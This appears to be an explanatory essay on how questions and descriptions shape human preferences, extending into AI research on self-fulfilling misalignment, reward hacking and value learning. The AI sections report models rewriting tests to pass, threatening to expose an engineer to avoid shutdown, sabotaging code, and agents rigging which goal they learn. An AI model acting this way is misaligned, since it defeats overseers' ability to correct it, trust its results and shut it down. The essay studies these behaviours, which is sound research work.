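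Wilson and colleagues think the women's usual taste returned once they had forgotten their reasons. This is plausible, but it does not easily explain why women who gave reasons and still took a Monet or a Van Gogh were less happy with their choice than women who took the same posters without giving reasons. Their averages were −0.11 and 0.27, after adjusting for earlier ratings. If the regret had come only from choosing a humorous poster, these two groups should have been about equally happy. Perhaps some women had switched from one painter to the other. The numbers are too small to tell, since only six women who had given reasons and chosen a humorous poster answered the later questions.

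### Reasons that are easy to say

The proposed explanation is that people often cannot say exactly why they like something. When they try, they think of reasons that sound sensible and are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with why they liked it. They then adopt the opinion those reasons support.

An invented example shows how this could lead to regret. Suppose a student's opinion of a poster normally depends 80 per cent on its mood and 20 per cent on its subject. She gives the Monet 9 for mood and 3 for subject, so her overall rating is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. She gives the cat 4 for mood and 8 for subject, which comes to 4.8. But mood is harder to write about than a cat on a rope. If writing shifts the weights to 30 per cent for mood and 70 per cent for subject, the Monet falls to 4.8 and the cat rises to 6.8, so she takes the cat. Three weeks later the old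 weights have returned, and her rating of the cat has dropped back to 4.8, below the 7.8 she would now give the Monet.

The women's reasons support part of this account. Those who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons didn't much care for these posters. The opinion implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched her ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. But Wilson and colleagues hadn't measured these women's opinions before they wrote their reasons, and had to infer their usual taste from the women who gave none.

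The same thing could happen at lunch. The woman may like teaching mostly for something she finds hard to name, such as the pause just before a trainee understands, but she tells her friend that she is patient and that mentoring looks good in her annual review. If she takes these for her real reasons, she may give up a trainee to run the firm's mentoring scheme, which needs even more patience and looks even better, and within months be sick of its spreadsheets. Even if, as Taylor suggests, putting a feeling into words can be part of having it, the first words she finds may not fit the feeling.

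Newell and Shanks are more sceptical about the jam experiment. They suggest in The MIT Press Reader that students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought the experimenters wanted consistency. Most students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten some of the tastes and relied on what was easy to describe. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts', but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

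In a related study, Nalini Ambady had people watch short clips of college teachers and judge how effective the teachers were. People who spent a minute listing reasons for each judgment were much less accurate than people who waited a minute, so the delay does not explain the difference. This suggests that the jam result was not a fluke, but the study tested judgments of other people, not preferences.

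The effect also has limits. In the poster study, it was concentrated among women who had taken few art courses. Those who gave no reasons rated the art posters 7.4 on average, while those who gave reasons rated them 5.6. Among women with more training, the averages were 6.3 and 6.5. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well have more consistent beliefs about it, so whichever reasons come to mind will lead to the same judgment. Some preferences are also easy to explain. People who like a can opener, for example, can probably give the real reasons.

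The effect also depends on whether the question asks for reasons. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which people focused on how they felt, without explaining it, and their attitudes did not shift in this way. If the friend had asked "What is it like when you teach?", the woman might have kept the same preferences. Thinking for longer may not help much, since people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once.

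More guidance might change preferences. In *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories*, people who learned to reflect on music came to like songs from a type they had not favoured, but did not come to like their favourite type more. The researchers argue that this was not just confusion about preferences. The training may have given people something new to hear in the songs, much as a year with trainees might give the woman something new to enjoy.

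### Asking people what they will do

Asking people to predict their own behaviour can also change what they do. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman published an experiment in which callers asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. About 48 per cent predicted that they would. When someone else made the real request three days later, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had received no earlier call.

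Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect. Without the call, people would have done far less than they predicted, but making the prediction brought their behaviour much closer to it. In the terms of the earlier sketch, a belief of 0.48 produced a response of 0.31, so the belief was still too high.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. In a 1987 paper, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found that asking students whether they would vote made them considerably more likely to vote. In a 2003 paper, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the test with more than a thousand voters and found no such increase. A meta-analysis by Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) put the average effect of such questions across 116 tests at 0.24 standard deviations. Another by Sarah Wilding and colleagues in the same year put it at 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully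 controlled studies. An effect of 0.14 would raise the share of people who do something from 50 per cent to roughly 56.

Even that may be too high. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) pooled randomised trials on health behaviour and found an average effect of 0.09. They also found signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. If that happened here, the true average is lower than 0.09.

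The householders who accepted the ugly sign may not have cared more about road deaths than before. Likewise, a Bloomington resident may not have come to care more about cancer research. She may have needed only a reminder that she cared about it, or she may have disliked going back on her word.

### A price from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people asked for a price simply report how much they want something. The study involved 55 business students and six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar price, so 34 became $34. She said whether she would buy each product at that price, then stated the most she would pay for it. A random device could make either answer binding, which gave her a reason to answer honestly.

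The digits carry no information about wine, but students with higher numbers offered more for everything. These were the average bids of the students in the lowest, middle and highest fifths of the social security numbers:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $13.45 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $29.27 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $12.55 | $27.91 |
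| Rare wine | $11.73 | $18.09 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $15.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $12.45 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95 per cent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The researchers called this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings coherent arbitrariness. Someone who saw only one student's bids would think that the student knew exactly what she wanted.

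They suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would certainly buy the ordinary wine below $5 and certainly refuse it above $30, but has no settled view in between. If her digits are 25, she has to decide somehow, and might say yes. From then on she treats the ordinary wine as worth at least $25, so the rare wine must be worth more. Her later answers are consistent with the first, but they could have been just as consistent if she had started from $10.

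The students may have been unsure what the products were like. Ariely and colleagues therefore turned to an unpleasant noise, which they played to 132 people at MIT before asking for any price, so that everyone knew what it was like. Some people first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others for 50 cents, and a third group considered no price. Over nine rounds, people who had considered 50 cents demanded an average of about 60 cents to listen again, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and about 44 cents for those who had considered no price.

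Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects this large. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) found that an arbitrary number shifted what people would pay, though less among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the experiment with the noise and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Each fifth of the original 55 business students contained about 11 people, so the threefold differences may well be partly luck. An arbitrary number probably can change what people will pay, but usually by much less than in the table.

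### Revealed, disturbed or built

A question in these studies may do one of three things. It may reveal a preference the person already had. It may change what she reports without changing her preference. Or it may create a preference where she had none, or only a vague one. Psychologists call this last kind of preference "constructed" because people form it when they need an answer, using whatever information is in front of them.

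Random assignment is the simplest way to test the first reading. If questions only reveal preferences, groups that differ only in the question they heard should give the same answers on average. The groups of women in the poster study gave different answers, and so did the groups of business students. But a question can also give people information. A person who hears "Would you pay for this?" might conclude that it must be good and revise her opinion.

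*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports an experiment designed to rule this out. Ariely read his large class at MIT a minute of Walt Whitman's poetry and announced a 15-minute reading a few days later. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit considered whether they would come if he paid them, and those whose number ended in an even digit considered whether they would pay to come. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who had considered paying said they would come for free, compared with 9 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

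Anyone could hardly have learned much about the poetry from an odd digit, so the difference counts strongly against the idea that the first question only revealed a preference or passed on information. The researchers also argue that any pressure to please the experimenter would have been the same in both groups. This is less certain, because a student who has just considered being paid might feel foolish offering to come for free.

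The result doesn't decide between the other two interpretations, since the students answered everything in one sitting. A later test could separate them. If the question only distorted what students reported, their answers should return to what they would have been without it. If it helped form a preference, the two groups should still differ, including in new choices that nobody has connected with the question. An experimenter could invite the poetry class to a different reading a month later, through another lecturer, and compare how many came from each group.

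The poster study is the only one of these that followed people's satisfaction for weeks, and its results mostly support disturbance. The women said they liked the cat posters, acted on it, and were less pleased later, as one would expect if their older taste had survived. But the disturbance also guided a real choice for an afternoon, so one might call it a temporary preference. The woman at lunch could act sincerely on such a preference and regret it by the following month.

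The effect on Sherman's residents lasted at least three days. Testing whether they had also come to care more about the charity would require giving them a chance to help it privately, in a way they had never made a prediction about.

The best evidence that a question can build a preference is the pricing of the noise, because people presumably don't already have a price for hearing high-pitched screams. But even if the groups' prices had stayed different for a year, this would show only that the question had changed them, since it could have replaced one definite price with another. To show that there was no definite price before, a researcher would need evidence from people who had not yet faced the question, and she can ask each of them for a first price only once. She could instead offer them many small choices without naming a sum, such as between sitting in a noisy room near the door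 and a quiet one up two flights of stairs, and see whether each person chose consistently. If someone's choices were erratic before the question and steady afterwards, that would be fairly good evidence that the question had built a preference.

Questions can reveal some of a person's preferences and create others. If a student would always pay $3 for the wine and never pay $60, a question could reveal that preference, but it could also determine what price the student would pay within that range. Nearly all of the business students also seem to have known that they wanted the keyboard more than the trackball. Similarly, the woman may be quite sure that she would rather teach than polish slides, but have no idea until her manager asks whether she would take a lower salary to teach.

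## Can descriptions of an AI model's values shape them?

Researchers can train several language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions or carry out tasks, on nearly the same text, vary what it contains about AI, and give them all the same tests. Nobody can run a similar experiment on the woman by raising two copies of her, telling one from childhood that she is a born teacher and the other that she only wants admiration, and seeing what each comes to care about. Biggs's test is much easier to apply to language models because researchers can see what follows from a different description.

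They also have a practical reason to try. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, raised the worry that such text makes models behave in the ways it describes in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He called this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is roughly one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Turner says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

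### From a story to an action

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of a text. To predict a story about a crew planning to switch off the ship's computer, the model has to learn how computers in such stories tend to behave. It learns about other characters, such as jealous husbands and patient nurses, in the same way.

In post-training, developers teach the model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful AI assistant. They can't cover every situation, so in an unfamiliar one the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would act. If most of the AIs in its training text resisted being switched off, the assistant may resist too, even if nobody in the conversation has mentioned those AIs.

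In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call these expectations an alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when told to play a given character. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes the process as a feedback loop in which people write about how AI systems behave and developers then train new systems on that writing. The writing therefore often changes a different system from the one it describes.

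### Documents about cheating

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether descriptions alone could change a model's behaviour. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, is about reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored. For example, a model might rewrite the test that checks its program so that the program always passes.

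Researchers had a Claude model write two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as always hacking when it can, and the other described it as never hacking. Neither set contained examples of hacking for a model to copy, and both used words related to hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone can't easily explain a difference in their effects. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other.

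The researchers tested the models on tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. One of their most capable models hacked 4.7 per cent of the time before this training, 9.1 per cent after the pro-hacking documents and 3.5 per cent after the anti-hacking ones. For another, a version of Claude Haiku, the figures were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 per cent. After the pro-hacking documents, the larger of these two models also reasoned explicitly about how to get reward 7.3 per cent of the time, up from 0.5 per cent. Two smaller models each did not respond to one of the two sets of documents.

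But the documents described Claude's training as well as its aims. In the pro-hacking set, Anthropic's training tasks were easy to exploit, and cheating was the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other set, the tasks were secure, and following the user's wishes earned the most reward. A model that cared only about reward would have had more reason to cheat if it believed the first set, just as the woman might spend more time on training if she heard that trainees learn fast. Some of the effect could therefore be a change in the model's beliefs about the world.

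Much of the effect also disappeared after more realistic post-training. Attempts to overwrite tests, already very rare, fell to about zero. The extra deception disappeared too, except that deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent under one method. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. Models trained on the anti-hacking documents still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.

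Another experiment suggests that a description can have effects that are hard to detect. After supervised training, all the models reasoned very little about reward. Hu and colleagues then trained them on tasks that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained earlier on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. The researchers call all of this work preliminary.

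### Good and bad AIs from the beginning

Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch so they could vary the descriptions of AI in the pretraining text. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. Others learned from ordinary text plus invented articles, lectures and stories in which AIs facing difficult choices behaved either badly or well. The invented texts made up about 1 per cent of those models' training text, roughly the length of forty thousand novels.

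Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers asked every question in several wordings and with the two actions in both orders. They also trained some models on ordinary text and added the invented documents only at the end. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose the misaligned action after being told it was an AI.

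| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good AIs added at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Adding text about good AIs throughout lowered the rate by 35.5 points, and 28.6 points of that reduction, about four fifths, survived post-training. Adding it only at the end produced a larger initial reduction, of which about three fifths survived. Adding text about bad AIs at the end raised the rate by 28.8 points, but less than a quarter of that increase remained after post-training.

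After post-training, the model whose pretraining data included added text about badly behaved AIs throughout chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained on ordinary text, the opposite of the expected effect. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress. If so, describing AIs as badly behaved would be partly self-defeating, though only because of the later training.

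The invented documents described situations much like those in the questions, and there were on average about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, so a model might have learned the answers without learning anything more general. To check this, the researchers also tested the models on 1,503 questions for which they wrote no documents. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about good AIs throughout chose the misaligned action on 6 per cent of these questions, compared with 40 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding documents about bad AIs throughout training made no difference on these questions, but adding them at the end raised the rate to 68 per cent.

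The evidence about ordinary web text is weaker. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent. The model trained on ordinary web text had the strongest tendency to favour one position, which could account for some of the gap between its 44.7 per cent and the 30.9 per cent of the model that had seen little about AI. The 73.5 per cent figure is much harder to explain this way. Because training is expensive, the researchers didn't repeat it from different random starting points, so they can't say how much the rates would vary by chance.

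Even if such text matters in bulk, a single story probably doesn't, as AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues. It adds that if the effect proves important, companies should clean their training data rather than ask everyone to stop discussing the risks. The results above fit this view, although adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

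### Where did the blackmail come from?

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented scenarios. In one, a model learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations: post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it might have failed to remove behaviour that came from pretraining. The company favours the second. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports a more specific claim, that the main source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

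The technical post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed evidence. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This is what one would expect if post-training had improved the Claude character more than the model's general picture of AI. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and act) cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which further improved the models' behaviour.

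An online critic objected that none of this shows that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail. The most efficient remedy in the research used conversations, not stories, in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. About 3 million tokens of these worked as well as some 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant itself resisted temptation. The critic also pointed out that a model could have learned to blackmail from stories about people, such as an angry employee about to lose his job.

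One reply was that the best treatment for a problem doesn't have to reverse its cause, just as aspirin can cure a headache caused by a noisy office. Good advice could therefore be the stronger treatment even if bad stories caused the problem. The reply added that the success of the good stories still shows that a model's expectations about AI affect what it does after ordinary post-training. The critic accepted that the results fit Anthropic's claim but thought they fit other claims equally well.

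The reply is a reasonable defence of the broader claim that pretraining matters. But the critic seems right about evil AIs, because adding good stories can't show which of the original texts did the harm. A better test would remove fictional AI villains from one model's training text and human blackmailers from another's, then check whether each model blackmails the engineer. Tice and colleagues came closest when they trained a model on text that said little about AI, but they removed friendly and neutral accounts along with the hostile ones.

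The two groups also got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues tried adding long stories with admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, but these had much less effect than the documents about difficult choices. They suspect that too much of each story was about plot and scenery. The stories that worked for Kutasov and colleagues often explained why a character acted as it did, which may have helped, but the two groups also used different models and tests.

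### Good behaviour and good values

A value guides choices across many situations, so a better score on one kind of test is only modest evidence of a change in values. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on scenarios like the blackmail test lowered the blackmail rate without improving behaviour on a broader set of checks. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training was more general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

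The text about good AIs in the pretraining experiment also had a fairly narrow effect. It lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test but hardly changed broader traits such as extraversion. It did not keep a model from becoming generally misaligned when the researchers later trained it on a narrow set of harmful examples. Finally, a multiple-choice answer shows only which action a model selects, which may differ from what it would do with access to someone's email.

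A model may also learn a description without applying it to itself. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution some questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Moran's patient, who believes his analyst's account of his resentment but can't yet express it as his own, is in a somewhat similar position. But it is unclear whether a model's answer about what it thinks reflects anything more than a different set of learned associations.

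### Conclusions of the model's own

In all these experiments, people supplied the description and trained the model on it. The woman with the trainees reached her own conclusion about what she valued, and the FIAT hypothesis is about conclusions like hers. The experiments show that descriptions in training can shape a model's behaviour, but they don't show that a model's own conclusions about its values can change those values.

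In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans discusses a model trained on harmless personal preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite soup and composer. After training, the model began to identify as Hitler. This resembles FIAT, since a few scattered preferences led to a character that would explain them. But the same training produced both the preferences and the new identity, so the result doesn't show that an inference about who it was had a separate effect on the model.

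Narrow training can lead a model to misbehave more broadly, which is usually called *emergent misalignment*, and the way the model's instructions frame an action can affect this spread. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which models learned to cheat on more than 99 per cent of tasks. When a one-line change to their instructions presented cheating as acceptable, they cheated just as much but ended up 75 to 90 per cent less misaligned in other ways. The proposed explanation is that models learn from pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and that the new instruction breaks the association. As with the woman's eleven evenings, the same behaviour led to different results depending on how it was interpreted, but here the researchers chose the interpretation.

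Asking models about themselves won't settle the matter either. In an interview with AXRP (2025), Evans suggests that a model that had acquired an unexpected goal might be able to report it, because the goal would be influencing its behaviour. But the model could also repeat what its training text led it to expect of an AI. And if a model's conclusions can change its goals, an accurate report might describe a goal that an earlier report helped create. Gavin Leech, quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, proposes deliberately doing something similar by treating models as though they had stable preferences and getting that idea into the training data.

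None of these experiments directly tests whether a model's own inferences about its values change them. An inference can affect the model's later answers in the same conversation. But a model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, so the inference can affect other conversations only if the model has access to its notes or someone trains on the transcript.

Researchers could pick a record of a model's past choices that fits two different goals, show it to several copies of the model, and randomly steer each copy towards explaining the choices by one of those goals. They could then train each copy on the explanation it had written, without any new examples of how to act, and see what it chose in unfamiliar situations. Other copies would train on equally persuasive explanations written by someone else. If both groups changed by the same amount, the explanation itself would be causing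 the change, and it would make no difference whether the model had reached it by examining itself.

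## When is it acceptable for an inquiry to change values?

When Anthropic trains a model on stories about well-behaved AIs, it has already decided how it wants the model to behave and can judge the result by that. Nobody decided in advance what the woman with the trainees should value. To judge whether her year of teaching changed her for the better, she has to use some set of values, and the year may have changed those too.

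Suppose that before the year she cared mostly about finishing projects. She would have thought then that turning down a promotion to keep two trainees meant she had lost her way. Now she has turned one down, is glad she did, and thinks her earlier self was missing something. At each point she would favor the values she held at the time, so neither set is a neutral standard for judging the change.

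People can be glad of changes that almost everyone would condemn. Someone whom a cult has brainwashed, for example, may be sincerely grateful to it. So neither the woman's gladness nor her earlier dismay can show by itself whether the change was acceptable.

### Working towards a value

In *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, her podcast with the economist Robin Hanson, Agnes Callard describes aspiration as coming to value something new, over time and by one's own rational effort. On her account, a person can change values without leaping blindly from one set to another. The aspirant must come to value the new thing for its own sake. Someone who tries to enjoy exercise for the sake of her health is engaged in what Callard calls self-cultivation, because she is serving a value she already has. Someone who works for years towards a fortune she already wants is merely ambitious.

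It is puzzling how anyone could have a good reason to pursue a value she doesn't yet hold. Nora Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, summarises Callard's answer that the aspirant acts on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". For example, a man may have heard a little classical music and trust the friends who love it. He then tries to like the music by attending to what might be good in it, rather than just waiting to enjoy it. Similarly, the woman may have seen a colleague's face clear one evening and suspected that something in this was worth caring about. If she sees a little more of it each month, she need not rely entirely on her old values or her new ones.

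Hanson objects that such people may only be learning about values they already had. He imagines someone who thinks he hates mushrooms, enjoys a lasagne with a few in it, then enjoys a mushroom sauce, and finally admits that he likes them. The man would have liked mushrooms twelve years earlier if he had tried them. In standard decision theory, a person assigns a fixed value to each possible state of the world, and learning only rules some of those states out. On this view, the man has discovered that he is in a state in which he likes mushrooms.

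Callard replies that anyone who comes to do something must have had the potential to do it, so the man's potential shows very little. A student who learns a theorem could say she was always the sort of person who would accept it, but she still had to learn it. The theorem was true before she learned it, which fits Callard's view that the world is full of good things people can't yet appreciate. But Hanson can still ask whether the student's values changed or only her knowledge, so the comparison only partly helps Callard.

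Ammann proposes that a value has changed, rather than been discovered, only if the person could, in the relevant sense, have developed differently. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might conclude that a strong state is the best protection against violence. If her early feelings left both possibilities open, her later pacifism wasn't already present in her. By this standard, the man probably discovered his taste for mushrooms, whereas the woman changed her values if she could as easily have come to care about running the department.

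Aspiration can also go wrong. Callard admits that people sometimes become so determined to see the value in a field, or to fall in love with someone, that they keep trying long after they should have stopped. A recruit to a cult may also think she glimpses something good in its teachings. A partial grasp of a value gives her a reason to investigate, but it doesn't guarantee that the investigation will be fair.

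### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value changes by how they come about. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions.

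In one of Ammann's examples, Daniel is so bored by jazz that he falls asleep at a concert. He suspects that he is missing something, listens attentively for several weeks, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz too, but only because she has joined a cult that reveres it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. They end up with the same value, so Elsa's case must be worse because of how she acquired it. Ammann suggests judging such a change by how far the person directs it herself and how far she can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. Daniel, for example, could have stopped going to concerts whenever he liked.

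Finley's case is harder to judge. A website keeps recommending videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, going to jazz concerts and reading books about the music. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but he or she had no earlier inkling that jazz might be worth exploring. The company chose the videos largely to make money, and may have made them hard to stop watching. Ammann thinks this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nguyen's cases of value capture, such as the friends who let step counts ruin their holiday, seem similarly unclear.

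The woman meets the first criterion better if she volunteered to train people than if her manager talked her into it. The second criterion is harder to apply. She could stop training people at any time, but the more she thinks of herself as a teacher, the less she wants to. Being free to stop a change is weak protection if the change gradually removes the wish to stop it.

In other cases the second criterion looks too strict. Ammann mentions the philosopher L. A. Paul's account of transformative experiences, which change people in ways they can't fully foresee. Becoming a parent is one such experience. It is nearly irreversible, yet few people would call it illegitimate for a couple to have a child they want. One of Ammann's readers compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway, and thought such a change could be acceptable if the person would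 endorse it both now and with much fuller knowledge.

Ammann concedes that her standard would forbid some good changes. It would probably rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She still prefers the standard, partly because she doubts there is a single answer to what a person would endorse if they knew more.

### More than one ideal self

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. The idealised version might know all the relevant facts, reason without bias and have resolved her inner conflicts. This view explains how people can be wrong about what to value. Suppose Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. If he knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness, so his concern is a mistake by his own standards.

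The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that nobody can settle what to value simply by trying to approximate an ideal self. Idealisation is easy in a case like Alfred's, where the person is wrong about a plain fact. But people also want it to resolve conflicts between their values, and different ways of reflecting may resolve those conflicts differently.

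Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel tends to turn its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She has to decide whether her ideal self has read it. If she reads it, she will say that it showed her a better way to live, but if she doesn't, she may go on thinking that it would have brainwashed her. Telling her to choose the procedure that preserves her true values doesn't help, because the procedure was supposed to determine what those values are.

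She could rely on her present opinions about good reflection, but these may be too vague to settle the matter, and it is unclear why they should outrank her present commitment to altruism. She could instead ask which procedure her ideal self would choose, but she can't identify that self until she has chosen a procedure. Carlsmith concludes that she has to make part of the choice herself. She can correct her factual mistakes and imagine what wiser versions of herself would advise, but she has to decide how much authority to give each version.

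One reader, who is undecided about whether there are objective facts about value, thought Carlsmith was too quick to treat unanswered questions as unanswerable. People may just not be clever enough to have found the answer yet. Even so, the altruist has to decide about the novel before anyone finds the answer.

A separate online discussion about reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting her principles and particular judgments until they fit together, shows how much the outcome of reflection can depend on where it starts. Two people disagreed about whether they would keep boredom as a value or be content to enjoy the same thing forever. One pointed out that if they reached equilibrium by repeatedly modifying themselves, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simpler values, while the other would begin by weakening theirs, and they could end up with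 very different values. The other agreed, and added that people could diverge just by thinking if they began with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts. A reflective person could settle on either set of values and find nothing wrong with it, much as the S-shaped curve has two stable fixed points.

One of Carlsmith's readers hoped to avoid the worst of this by having the person take small steps and approve each one before taking the next. But many small steps can add up to a large change. A commenter on Ammann's work imagined Gandhi being offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent more like a mass murderer. He might take it for the good he could do with the money. He would then be slightly more willing to take another, and after enough pills he would be someone the original Gandhi would have done anything to stop. He could sign a contract limiting himself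 to one pill, but that would bind a later self who might disagree.

### A learner that chooses whom to ask

The answer to a question about values can also be convenient for whoever is asking. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study this problem in artificial agents that learn their goal while pursuing it (*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, 2020).

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The child scores 10 by the banker's standard and 1 by the doctor's, because success in banking is easier. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and simply maximises its eventual score, it will ask its mother.

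Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right:

| Whom the child asks | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child adopts | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child asks its mother because it compares a score of 9 as a banker with a score of 1 as a doctor. It accepts the sure loss of a point to acquire the easier goal.

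A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it will learn. To check, one averages the goals it might learn under each plan of action, weighted by their probabilities. If the average is the same for every plan, the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which a process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner is discovering, not on its actions.

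If the parents always agree, asking either one just tells the child their shared answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the child has an even chance of either goal whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines its goal.

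Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white with the goal that white wins, or plays black with the goal that black wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Whether or not it does, there is an even chance that its goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But if it makes the swap, its goal will always be for its opponent to win, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

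Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the career example on a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask them. As long as it stayed undecided, it got credit for half the money's value, so it went straight for the money. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, but it could have scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

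The proposed remedy is to tie the agent's goal to something it can't affect. An agent told to follow the instructions someone put in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what they are. If the instructions will go into the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write them itself. Its designers could instead tell it to follow whatever instructions they would have written if they had never switched it on.

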